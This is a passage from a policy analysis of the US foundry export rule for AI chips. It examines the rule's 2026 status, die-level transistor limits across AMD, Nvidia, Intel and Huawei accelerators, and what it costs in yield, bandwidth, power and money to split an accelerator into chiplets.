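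SIA seems to have anticipated part of this problem. As a fallback, it suggested limiting the exemption to small chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as die-to-die connections. This limit would exclude most dies that could work as parts of a larger accelerator. But many harmless chiplets would also lose the exemption, and foundries would have to check layouts for die-to-die links.

Foundries often put designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost of prototypes, and usually make a few hundred dies of each design. SIA also asked BIS to exempt these multi-project wafers, or at least to accept the foundry's statement that each die has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It argued that each die's transistor count is fixed once the wafer has been cut, which minimises the risk of someone packaging the dies into a more powerful chip. This argument fails because a fixed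 count per die doesn't limit the number of dies in a package.

The small volume is a better argument. SIA proposed a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer for each production run. At four dies per package, 600 dies would make 150 accelerators, too few for a large training cluster. If one customer's dies filled all ten wafers, they would hold roughly 4,000 dies of 150 square millimetres, enough for 1,000 accelerators, but on a shared wafer each customer gets only a fraction of the area.

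The other request covers test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, some of which go to a packaging house and then return to the foundry. The industry's case here is strong, since BIS's stated worry was about customers who misrepresent their designs, and these chips have no customer. SIA's proposed wording would also apply only to chips that return to the foundry.

SIA also pointed out that the rules let companies that only test chips join the list of approved packaging houses. In its view, only the company that assembles the package can confirm the transistor count. Accepting this point would help BIS make the attestations more reliable. Unlike most of the requests, it would tighten the rule.

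### The rule's status in December 2026

The foundry rule is still in force, but BIS has narrowed it for some designers and removed a worldwide licence requirement it originally depended on. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued one day before the foundry rule. The Diffusion Rule required a licence for 3A090.a chips to every destination, and the foundry rule made foundries presume that their dies were such chips. A foundry without evidence to rebut the presumption therefore needed a licence, or an exception, wherever it sent the die.

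In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Sources disagree on whether the announcement covered the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported in August 2026 that it did. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the foundry rule remained in effect. The law firm's account fits BIS's conduct better, since the agency extended a deadline in the foundry rule in April 2026 and amended the rule again in November.

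The confusion nevertheless had a basis, because BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. A foundry could accept that a die was presumptively controlled and still conclude that it needed no licence for the destination. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, complained in a letter that the announcement had "created ambiguity" over exports of unpackaged dies. Tom's Hardware quotes his concern that foundries might now send advanced dies to non-approved designers outside China without the required checks. He said Huawei had obtained TSMC dies through this kind of export, using the company Sophgo as a front.

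Only one of the two changes earlier in 2026 changed the foundry rule. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised how it reviews licence applications for China and Macau but did not amend the part of the regulations that contains Note 1. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a cut-off date for authorised designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Until that date, any designer that meets the conditions on location, ownership and reporting counts as authorised. After that, a designer must also have applied to become approved, and its authorised status ends 180 days after the application.

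The extension gave designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications, from which BIS expected to approve about 20 more designers. It also kept the least-vetted route open for another eight months. The April rule changed only the date, so it granted none of SIA's exemptions. It also left early applicants in an odd position. On a literal reading, a company that applied on 1 June 2026 and is still waiting for an answer would lose its status when the cut-off arrives, because its 180 days would have run out by the end of November.

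BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. Designers in places that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to rebut the foundry presumption. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change took effect on 19 November and depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

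The details come from the Korean trade press. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging house no longer helps a designer in one of the five countries, or in the US country groups of concern (D:1, D:4 and D:5). The same applies if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Only the designer route remains for these companies, and a company headquartered in a D:5 country cannot become approved. On this account, the position in early December 2026 is:

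| Designer | Can its own statement clear the die? | Can a package count clear the die? |
|---|---|---|
| Based in Taiwan or a partner country, with no disqualifying location or parent | Yes, under the looser conditions until 31 December | Yes |
| Based in one of the five added countries, or with a parent there | Only if approved or authorised | No |
| Headquartered in China or another D:5 country | No | No |
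| Based in a country on none of these lists | Only if approved | Yes |

이 describes the rule's purpose as stopping Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and splitting chip designs to stay below the transistor limit so that Korean and Taiwanese foundries will make them. BIS gives a more general reason, which is that it wants oversight of companies headquartered in certain countries that use advanced chip factories in third countries.

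The amendment burdens honest companies. Smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the package count, according to 이, and those in Singapore or Malaysia now have to seek approval even for a modest chip in a single-die package. In 2025, BIS would accept a vetted packager's count for a designer it knew nothing about. Now BIS has to approve the designers it considers most likely to divert chips, even if the packager's count is correct.

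## Which accelerators already use dies small enough to pass a die-level test?

AMD's accelerators contain computing dies small enough to pass a die-level limit of 30 billion transistors, while Nvidia's dies are far over it. AMD's MI300X has 153 billion transistors, five times that limit, but none of its computing dies has more than 19 billion. Each die in Nvidia's Blackwell has about 104 billion, so Blackwell exceeds the limit whether it applies to each die or to the whole package.

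The foundry rule's limit of 30 billion transistors and the 2023 warning sign's figure of 50 billion both apply to finished products, not bare dies. Applying them to single dies shows what a foundry would miss if it could count only the transistors on the dies it makes. AMD showed the MI300 family publicly before the first of these figures appeared in October 2023, so AMD can't have chosen the design to stay below them.

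### How AMD, Nvidia and Intel divide their accelerators

The MI300X has twelve logic dies. According to TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*, eight computing dies made at 5 nm sit on top of four base dies made at 6 nm, which hold cache and connect the package to its memory. Smith and Alla (2024), in *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture*, report a total of 153 billion transistors but don't give a count for each die. Dividing the total by eight gives an upper limit of about 19 billion transistors per computing die, because the total also includes the base dies' transistors.

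A sister product, the MI300A, allows a closer estimate. It has six computing dies and three processor dies instead of eight computing dies, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Data Center APU Pictured Up Close* puts its total at 146 billion transistors. If the base dies are the same, replacing the three processor dies with two computing dies adds 7 billion transistors. AMD's processor dies of that generation have about 6.5 billion each, so a computing die would have about 13 billion.

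For the MI355X, AMD moved the computing dies to 3 nm and merged the four base dies into two. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) reports that the computing die stayed at 110 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* reports that the package total rose to 185 billion transistors, so each of the eight computing dies has at most about 23 billion.

The newest model, the MI455X, came out in July 2026. AMD gives a total of 320 billion transistors, spread over eight computing dies made at 2 nm and four other dies made at 3 nm, two for cache and internal wiring and two for input and output. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* notes that AMD discloses neither the size nor the transistor count of the individual dies. Each computing die can have at most 40 billion transistors, an eighth of the total, which is under 50 billion but could be over 30 billion.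 Each is under 30 billion only if the other four dies have more than 80 billion between them. Their 192 megabytes of cache would account for about 10 billion, at the usual six transistors per bit, and the rest is unknown.

Nvidia makes its dies about as large as the reticle limit allows. Tirumala and Wong (2024) explain that communication within a die is denser, faster and more energy-efficient than communication between dies. Blackwell joins two such dies with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second. Its successor, Rubin, also has two dies, and Nvidia says it has 336 billion transistors. Rubin Ultra will have four dies, according to PC Gamer. Adding dies of this size makes the package more powerful but doesn't help any of them pass a die-level test.

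Intel divided its Ponte Vecchio accelerator, sold as the Data Center GPU Max, more finely than anyone else. Intel counts 47 active dies, but these include 8 HBM stacks and 11 silicon bridges, which leaves 28 logic dies, 16 of which do the computing. Even if those 16 held all of the package's roughly 100 billion transistors, each would have only about 6 billion.

The table gives transistor counts in billions. Figures marked "at most" are the package total divided by the number of computing dies.

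| Accelerator | Computing dies | Other logic dies | Area of one computing die (mm²) | Transistors per computing die | Transistors per package | Limits the computing die passes | Limits the package passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 2 at 6 nm | none | about 720 | 29 | 58 | 30 and 50 | neither |
| AMD MI300X | 8 at 5 nm | 4 at 6 nm | 110 | at most 19 | 153 | 30 and 50 | neither |
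| AMD MI355X | 8 at 3 nm | 2 at 6 nm | 110 | at most 23 | 185 | 30 and 50 | neither |
| AMD MI455X | 8 at 2 nm | 4 at 3 nm | not disclosed | at most 40 | 320 | 50, perhaps 30 | neither |
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | 16 at 5 nm | 12 at 7 nm class | about 40 | at most 6 | about 100 | 30 and 50 | neither |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 at 5 nm class | none | 814 | 80 | 80 | neither | neither |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2 at 5 nm class | none | about 800 | 104 | 208 | neither | neither |
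| Nvidia Rubin | 2 at 3 nm | none listed | about 800 | about 168 | 336 | neither | neither |

TweakTown's *AMD unveils MI250X MCM GPU diagram* gives the count for the MI250X, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives the die area for Rubin. The MI250X needed only two dies to pass because it was made on an older node, which fitted fewer transistors on each die.

Google's documentation for Ironwood, the accelerator it introduced in 2025, describes two computing chiplets per package but gives no transistor counts, so Ironwood can't be checked against either limit.

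### What the density formula gives for the MI300X

The transistor counts above come from the accelerators' makers. Under the foundry rule, a foundry would normally calculate the count by multiplying each die's area by the maximum transistor density of its process node. For the MI300X, this gives a count well above AMD's figure.

The exact inputs are not public, so the calculation below has a low and a high version. The low version uses transistor densities from real products, about 130 million per square millimetre in Blackwell and 65 million in Nvidia's older Ampere, whose 7 nm process is closely related to 6 nm. It also assumes that each base die covers 220 square millimetres, the minimum needed to fit the two computing dies on top of it. The high version uses rough figures that analysts often quote: 170 million transistors per square millimetre for 5 nm, 115 million for 6 nm, and about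 370 square millimetres for a base die.

| | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| One computing die | 14 billion | 19 billion |
| One base die | 14 billion | 43 billion |
| Whole package | 172 billion | 320 billion |
| AMD's published total | 153 billion | 153 billion |

The formula overestimates by 12% in the low version and by more than 100% in the high version. The high version is probably closer to what a foundry would calculate, because the rule uses the maximum density of the process. The error doesn't change whether the whole package exceeds the limit, since all three totals are at least five times the limit.

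The error can change the result for a single die. The computing die passes in both versions, and would reach 30 billion transistors only at a density of 273 million per square millimetre. The base die, which holds cache and wiring and does none of the AI arithmetic, fails in the high version. A die-level test based on area could therefore fail an MI300X's base dies while passing all its computing dies.

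The MI250X would also get a different result if its transistors were estimated from die area. Each of its dies has 29 billion transistors by AMD's count, but 720 square millimetres at 115 million transistors per square millimetre gives 83 billion. The foundry would have to count the transistors in the design file for the die to pass.

As processes improve, a die must be smaller to stay below 30 billion transistors. The limit is about 230 square millimetres at Blackwell's density and 143 at Rubin's. The MI355X's computing die is smaller than both, at 110 square millimetres, but the maximum density of its 3 nm process is higher than Rubin's average, so the official estimate of its transistor count could come close to 30 billion.

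### The same dies under the performance thresholds

A computing die from the MI300X passes the transistor test but would fail the US performance test on its own. Smith and Alla give the accelerator a peak of 2,615 trillion operations per second at 8 bits on dense data, which is a TPP of about 20,900 for the package, or 2,615 for each computing die. Each die has an area of 110 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 24, four times the cut-off of 5.92. A single die sold for data centres would therefore fall under 3A090.a.

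An honest designer therefore couldn't describe this die as uncontrolled, even if they didn't mention the other seven. The transistor test matters more when the customer is dishonest, because they could misstate the performance.

AMD's later dies exceed the performance thresholds by more. The MI355X delivers 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so each computing die has a TPP of about 5,000 and is controlled at any density. If AMD's peak figure for the MI455X is for dense data, each of its eight computing dies has a TPP of about 20,100, which is higher than that of a whole H100.

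A designer who wanted every die to score below 1,600 would have to divide these products much further. Each MI300X die has 38 active compute units, which do the arithmetic. Only 23 would fit under the threshold, so the accelerator would need 14 computing dies instead of eight. On the MI455X, two compute units would use most of the allowance, so each die could hold only two instead of 32, and the full product would need 128 dies.

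This comparison also exposes a weakness in the package-level transistor limit, which permits more computing power with each generation unless BIS lowers it. The MI300X has a TPP of about 137 per billion transistors, and the MI455X about 500. At the newer ratio, a package with just under 30 billion transistors would score about 15,000, close to an H100's score. Roughly half the improvement comes from faster arithmetic at low precision. At 16 bits, the same package would score about 7,500, still well above 4,800.

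### What a foundry could infer from one computing die

A foundry that studied the layout of an MI300X compute die would have good reason to think it was part of a larger processor. TechInsights, an outside firm, advertises this kind of study of the finished product in its *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, which identifies the process node and measures how much of each die is logic, memory, input-output and analogue circuitry. A foundry already has the layout, so it could do this more easily, if its contract with the customer allows it.

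Most of the die consists of 40 identical compute units, two of which AMD leaves switched off as spares. Each unit contains four matrix cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once, as AI models require. This design suggests a graphics processor or an accelerator, but it isn't enough to tell which, because gaming chips also have matrix circuits.

The die's connections are better evidence of how the customer will use it. It has no HBM controllers and no ports for connections outside the package, because AMD put both on the base dies. Its main connection is an interface to the base die that carries 2.1 terabytes per second, about 16 times as much as the PCI Express port that links the whole accelerator to its server. A die like this can't work until someone joins it to another die, so a customer who called it a finished product would be lying.

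The MI455X's computing dies depend on neighbouring dies even more than the MI300X's do. Each computing die in the MI300X has its own 4-megabyte second-level cache. xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* describes how AMD replaced these caches with a shared 96-megabyte cache on the die below each group of four computing dies. A foundry would therefore find even less on the new computing die that could belong to a stand-alone chip.

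However, a die without a memory controller isn't necessarily for AI. The three CPU dies in the MI300A also reach memory through the base dies, and AMD builds ordinary server processors in much the same way. A foundry would have to look for dies with many matrix circuits, a very fast internal link and no memory controller, a combination that few harmless products are likely to have.

Even then, the foundry wouldn't know how many of the dies go into one package. AMD uses six in the MI300A and eight in the MI300X. Smith and Alla also describe how an operator can split the MI300X into eight partitions that work as separate processors with one computing die each. A die in this arrangement doesn't need the other seven, and a customer could plausibly claim to be making a small product with one computing die and one base die.

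A customer who expected such an inspection could also add a memory controller and an external port to each die to make it look more like a complete chip. The extra circuits would take up area and add transistors, but a die with 13 billion transistors could add many more before reaching 30 billion. Hiding the matrix circuits would be much harder, because the product needs them.

### Which ordinary processors a lower limit would catch

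A regulator could lower the die-level limit enough to cover AMD's computing dies, but it would then also cover phone processors. Covering the MI300X's dies would require a limit of about 13 billion transistors. Apple's A17 Pro, used in some of its 2023 phones, has 19 billion, and its M4, used in tablets and laptops, has 28 billion, so both would fail that test even though they pass one set at 30 billion.

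The XRING O1, a phone processor that the Chinese company Xiaomi announced in 2025, is an even closer match to the MI300X's computing die. It has 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres, while the MI300X die has at most 19 billion on 110. The official estimate would be higher for the phone chip because the two are made on different nodes. A foundry that considered only area and transistor count would have more reason to question the phone chip than the accelerator die.

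Phones sell in far greater numbers than accelerators, so a lower limit would mostly flag harmless orders. A limit low enough to cover Ponte Vecchio's computing dies, about 6 billion transistors, would also cover the processor dies in the MI300A. Accelerator designers could respond by dividing their chips again, which would gain a phone maker nothing.

Package-level limits also produce false alarms, mostly among larger products. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, has 92 billion transistors. Vera, the general-purpose server processor that Nvidia sells alongside Rubin, has 227 billion according to Wccftech, more than Blackwell. Counting the whole package correctly doesn't prevent these false alarms, because the products really do have that many transistors.

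The current transistor limit causes little trouble for approved designers like Nvidia and Apple, which can vouch for their own chips. But a designer that is neither approved nor authorised needs a packager to confirm the transistor count, and a large gaming or server chip would exceed the limit. Lowering the limit and applying it to dies would create the same problem for companies that make much smaller chips.

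HBM distinguishes AI accelerators from phones, laptops and gaming cards better than any transistor count. Every accelerator in the table has at least 80 gigabytes of it, while the other devices use cheaper kinds of memory. But the foundry doesn't see the HBM, and on AMD's designs the computing die doesn't contain the memory controller that would show that the chip uses HBM.

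## What does dividing an accelerator cost in yield, bandwidth, power and money?

Dividing a large accelerator into a few dies usually saves silicon through higher yield, and most of the saving comes from the first few cuts. Below roughly 80 to 100 square millimetres per die, the links between dies and the losses in assembly start to cost more than the higher yield saves.

The limit of 30 billion transistors per die sets the minimum number of dies. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so it would need at least three dies. Blackwell has 208 billion and would need at least seven, with 29.7 billion on each.

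Real designs may need more dies, because die-to-die links take up space. If links took up a tenth of each die, Blackwell would need eight dies, while the H100 would still need only three. A foundry that estimates transistors from area would require smaller dies. At the 170 million transistors per square millimetre that analysts quote for 5 nm, its estimate would reach 30 billion transistors for a die of 176 square millimetres. The H100's silicon would then need five dies and Blackwell's about ten.

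### How yield depends on die size

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the share of dies without a defect, A is the die's area, and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. A × D is therefore the average number of defects per die, and exp(−A × D) is the chance that a die has none. The H100's die covers 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it has 0.814 defects on average, so the yield is exp(−0.814), or about 44%.

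*Chiplet Cloud* (Peng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.1 for TSMC's 7 nm process. The table also shows 0.3 as an example of a less mature process. "Silicon used" is the wafer area needed for one H100's worth of working logic, before assembly losses.

| Number of parts | Area of each (mm²) | Yield at 0.1 | Silicon used at 0.1 (mm²) | Yield at 0.3 | Silicon used at 0.3 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
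| 1 | 814 | 44% | 1,840 | 9% | 9,360 |
| 3 | 271 | 76% | 1,070 | 44% | 1,840 |
| 4 | 204 | 82% | 1,000 | 54% | 1,500 |
| 10 | 81 | 92% | 880 | 78% | 1,040 |

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, dividing the die into four saves about 840 square millimetres of silicon per working accelerator, and dividing it into ten saves only another 115. At 0.3, four parts need less than a sixth of the silicon that the undivided die needs. Division is therefore most valuable to manufacturers whose processes produce many defects.

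Large dies do somewhat better in practice than this model predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several may hit the same die and leave its neighbours clean. Most cost studies therefore use the negative binomial model, which *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) recommends as more realistic:

Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

A smaller α means that defects are more clustered. With α at 3, the undivided die yields 49% instead of 44% at a defect density of 0.1, and 17% instead of 9% at 0.3. The yield of a quarter-size die hardly changes at 0.1 and rises from 54% to 57% at 0.3. Many dies that the formula counts as lost can also still be sold, because H100s are sold with some cores switched off.

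### Testing and assembly

Small dies save silicon only if the bad ones are removed before assembly. Without testing, the chance that four quarter-size dies all work is 0.82 to the fourth power, or 44%, the same as for the undivided die.

Tests miss some faults, so the share of dies that work is usually lower than the share that pass. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), an open-source cost model, treats the two shares separately. If 1% of the dies that pass are faulty, a package of ten has an almost 10% chance of containing at least one faulty die. The model also includes the cost of testing, the area that test contacts need on each die, and time on the bonding machine.

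Assembly can ruin good dies too. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, an early cost model for chiplets, give this formula for the loss:

Cost of wasted dies = cost of the good dies × (1 / (y₂ⁿ × y₃) − 1)

Here n is the number of dies, y₂ is the chance of successfully bonding one die, and y₃ is the chance of successfully attaching the interposer to the package's base. If y₂ is 99% and y₃ is perfect, a manufacturer of three-die packages loses an extra 3% of the value of its dies. The loss is 11% with ten dies and 49% with forty.

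The next table adds these losses to the simple yield model for an H100. It assumes that each bond succeeds 99% of the time and that links take up 10% of each die once the chip is divided, the same share Feng and Ma assume based on AMD's server processors.

| Dies per package | Area of each (mm²) | Silicon used at 0.1 (mm²) | Silicon used at 0.3 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 814 | 1,860 | 9,450 |
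| 3 | 301 | 1,260 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 226 | 1,180 | 1,860 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,090 | 1,310 |
| 20 | 45 | 1,160 | 1,270 |
| 40 | 23 | 1,380 | 1,450 |

On the better process, ten dies use the least silicon of the options shown, but only 7% less than four. On the worse process, twenty dies use the least, though ten are nearly as good. More reliable bonding would favour smaller dies, and Mishty and Sadi cite TSMC results close to 100%. The table leaves out two things that count against small dies. Links take up a larger share of a smaller die, and every failed package may also waste its HBM.

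### Huawei's smaller dies

Huawei has recently moved to smaller dies, probably to improve yield. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, its main model for 2026, has two of about 400 square millimetres each. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

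With the simple model, the change raises yield from 51% to 67% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and from 14% to 30% at 0.3. At the higher defect density, each wafer gives more than twice as much working silicon. SMIC does not publish its defect density, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, say its 7 nm yields were poor, partly because the Ascend dies were so large. They also say SMIC gave Ascend only a small part of its capacity because smaller phone processors made better business sense.

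Epoch AI calls yield the "likely reason" for the smaller dies, but Huawei has not confirmed this. A denser process may also have let Huawei fit more into less area. Die-level thresholds are an unlikely explanation. SMIC's newest process fits up to 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a 400 square millimetre die could hold 45 billion, well over the 30 billion threshold. The 950 also has a TPP of about 8,000, or 4,000 per die, so neither die would pass the US performance test.

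### What the links between dies must carry

Dividing an accelerator into chiplets means that some data that used to stay inside one die must cross a die-to-die link. Engineers judge these links by three measures.

One is bandwidth per millimetre of die edge. Link circuits mostly sit along the edge that faces the other die, and HBM connections also need edge space. Debendra Das Sharma, who chairs the consortium behind the UCIe standard for die-to-die links, told Design & Reuse that "whatever shoreline you have is fixed by the die size". The industry therefore tries to send more data through each millimetre.

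*ChipLight* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 658 gigabytes per second per millimetre of die edge for a recent UCIe link made at 3 nm. At that rate, the 10 terabytes per second between Blackwell's two dies would need about 15 millimetres of edge, roughly half of one side of an H100-size die. On a die with a quarter of the area, the same link would take up a whole side.

Newer links need less space. UCIe 3.0 doubles the top data rate and provides 1.7 to 2 times as much bandwidth per millimetre as the previous version, according to Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification*. The chip designer Alphawave Semi advertises more than 21 terabits (about 2.6 terabytes) per second per millimetre with advanced packaging, according to Converge Digest's *Alphawave Semi Tapes Out 64 Gbps UCIe Gen3 on TSMC 3nm*. At that density, Blackwell's link would fit into 4 millimetres. With cheaper standard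 packaging, the company advertises 3.6 terabits per second per millimetre, so the same link would need 22 millimetres.

The second measure is energy per bit, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Multiplying it by the number of bits sent per second gives the link's power. Ten terabytes per second is 80 trillion bits per second, so a link at 0.5 picojoules per bit uses 40 watts, and one at 5 picojoules per bit uses 400 watts. Bai and colleagues give 0.29 picojoules per bit for the recent UCIe link. The ranges below for stacking and interposers come from Mishty and Sadi.

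| Type of link | Energy per bit (picojoules) | Power at 10 terabytes per second (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked dies, TSMC's SoIC | 0.1 to 0.2 | 8 to 16 |
| Recent UCIe link on an interposer | 0.29 | 23 |
| TSMC's CoWoS interposer, general range | 0.2 to 0.5 | 16 to 40 |
| Example of a link between packages | 5 | 400 |

The last row is consistent with *SoC Construction Using UCIe* (Das Sharma, 2023), in which links inside a package use a twentieth of the power of links between packages. For comparison, Peng and colleagues' power model, derived from Nvidia's A100, gives about 400 watts for an entire accelerator of that size. Bandwidth of 10 terabytes per second is therefore practical inside a package, but hardly between packages.

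The third measure is delay. Mishty and Sadi model it for dies arranged in a grid, where data passes from neighbour to neighbour:

Delay = H × (wire delay + router delay) + waiting time + time to send the message

H, the number of steps between the two most distant dies, is m + n − 2 in an m-by-n grid. It is 2 for a two-by-two grid and 13 for a seven-by-eight grid. The wires add little delay, about 17 trillionths of a second for each millimetre-long step on an interposer. Routers and queues add more, and the time spent in queues depends on how much traffic the software creates.

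### How the penalty grows as dies shrink

Cutting a die into a finer grid creates more borders for data to cross. A two-by-two grid has two cuts across the full width of the original die, a three-by-three grid has four, and a six-by-six grid has ten. If each cut had to carry 10 terabytes per second, as Blackwell's single border does, at 0.5 picojoules per bit, the links would use 80 watts with four dies, 160 with nine and 400 with 36. Good software can reduce this power use by keeping related work on the same die.

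Links also take up a larger share of each die as dies get smaller. A strip of links half a millimetre deep around the edge of a square die would cover 14% of a 204 square millimetre die, 21% of an 81 square millimetre die and 35% of a 26 square millimetre die. A designer who has to keep each die below a fixed area must give up computing circuits or memory to make room for the links. *HYDRA* (2026), a design tool for chiplet systems that run language models, includes this trade-off in its search.

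The position of the cut matters as much as the number of cuts. *NOP GENERATOR* (Zhang and Shen, 2026) models the compute units and second-level cache on each computing die of AMD's MI300X as exchanging up to 6.45 terabytes per second, or 51.6 terabytes per second across all eight dies. AMD keeps this traffic inside the dies. Separating the compute units from their cache would send it over links between dies, which would take about 200 watts for all eight dies at the peak rate, assuming 0.5 picojoules per bit.

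Zhang and Shen have published software for anyone to use that chooses the cuts, links and packaging together. Across seven designs based on commercial processors and accelerators, it lowered the modelled package cost by 26.9% on average compared with layouts based on the original products. Part of the penalty for dividing a chip can therefore come from a poor choice of cuts.

Standard links make the work even easier. A presentation by the UCIe Consortium (2025) promotes dies that can be "manufactured anywhere and assembled anywhere". This would help honest designers, but also a buyer who wants to keep the foundry and the packaging house separate, who could license a proven link instead of inventing one.

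### What research designs achieved

Researchers have built or modelled accelerators with far more dies than commercial products use. Nvidia's Simba, a research design from 2019, connected 36 small accelerator chiplets in a grid inside one package. It ran already-trained neural networks, which is less demanding than training a large model.

In 2024, Mishty and Sadi used a program to search for the best design in a 900 square millimetre package. With up to 64 chiplets allowed, the best design it found had 60 dies of 26 square millimetres each, stacked in 30 pairs. In their model, this design had 1.52 times the throughput and 3.7 times the energy efficiency of a single 826 square millimetre die.

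These gains come from stacking, which fitted about 1.5 times as much logic into the same package, rather than from dividing the chip. The energy comparison also assumes that matching this throughput would take more than one undivided chip, connected outside the package. The reported 76-fold difference in die cost is even less informative, because it is close to the difference between a single large die and a single small one. With a 48% yield, the large die uses about 1,720 square millimetres of wafer. All 60 small dies, with a 97% yield, use about 1,610 in total, only 6% less. The package costs 1.62 times as much, or 1.28 times with almost perfect bonding.

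Bai and colleagues give better evidence on dividing an H100. They simulated clusters training a 235-billion-parameter language model, varying the size of the logic dies but not the computing power of each package or of the whole cluster. Cutting the dies to a quarter of the H100's size did not significantly reduce throughput, because fast links within the package carried the extra traffic. It also lowered the cluster's cost by about 23%.

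A quarter of an H100 would have about 20 billion transistors, so each die would stay under a limit of 30 billion even with added circuitry for links. The result comes from a simulation that optimised the network and the division of work along with the chip, and a buyer with weaker software would probably lose more. The simulated clusters also relied on optical links between packages. Even so, the study gives no reason to think that dividing an accelerator into four would make it unsuitable for training.

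### The cost in money

Yield savings are large as percentages but small in dollars per accelerator. Peng and colleagues assume a price of $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, or about 14 cents per square millimetre. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the silicon for one H100's worth of logic would then cost about $260 as a single die, $170 as four dies and $200 as forty. Newer wafers cost more, but Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. The extra $30 for using forty dies instead of four would probably not deter a buyer who can't get such an accelerator legally.

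Packaging also adds to the cost. For a 900 square millimetre chip at 7 nm, Feng and Ma find that assembling chiplets on an interposer costs about as much as the dies. They compare this with a single-die chip in a simple package, but an accelerator with HBM needs an interposer or something similar even when it has only one logic die. Dividing that die therefore adds less cost than in their comparison.

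The design cost per accelerator depends on how many the company sells. Feng and Ma calculate that an 800 square millimetre chip at 5 nm has to reach about two million units before dividing it into two chiplets pays off. The main reason is that each different die needs its own masks and engineering. Using identical dies avoids much of this expense. When Feng and Ma built three products from one, two and four copies of the same chiplet, the chip design cost of the largest fell by nearly three quarters.

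Hidden production would probably involve fewer accelerators, so each would carry more of the design cost. Peng and colleagues estimate a design cost of $35 million for their own accelerator. That would be $350 per accelerator if 100,000 were made, and $3,500 if 10,000 were made, which is far more than the silicon costs. But a buyer would pay most of the design cost for an undivided accelerator as well.

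### Connecting many packages by network

A buyer without advanced packaging could put each die in its own package and connect the packages by network. Each accelerator would then be weaker, so the buyer would need more of them, and bandwidth between dies would fall sharply. Blackwell's two dies share a 10-terabyte-per-second connection inside their package. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell can send 0.9 terabytes per second to other accelerators in its 72-accelerator rack and only 0.1 to those outside it.

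Peng and colleagues designed a system around this limit. Each chiplet has its own package and keeps the language model's data in memory on the die, so it needs neither HBM nor an interposer. Their best design for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, uses 13,056 dies of 140 square millimetres. Each die performs 5.5 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 88 if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. That is far below any US threshold, but the 136 chips in each server would have a combined TPP of about 12,000 if officials added up everything on a board, as CSET thinks they should. The system has been modelled but not built, and it is designed to run language models, not train them.

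Huawei has built systems on a similar principle, with much larger accelerators. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend accelerators across 16 racks, with 0.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192. Its peak performance at 4-bit precision equals that of about 1,210 Nvidia B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, so Huawei needs almost seven accelerators to match each B300.

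The gap is probably wider in practice. Any accelerator in one of Nvidia's racks can reach any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending data. Huawei can't do this for 8,192 accelerators, so it connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Epoch AI points out that Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte per second is what each accelerator can send into the network, and that data for a distant accelerator may be delayed on shared links. Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how much this slows real work.

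Some tasks suit such a network better than others. Many current language models are made up of numerous "experts" that each handle only some of the text. Operators can spread the experts over many accelerators, which gives the model more memory and each accelerator less work. Huawei says that 96% of the messages in this arrangement are only two bytes long, so the number of messages per second matters more than bandwidth. Training is harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend accelerators, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as an example of weak software, so the network may not have caused the failure.

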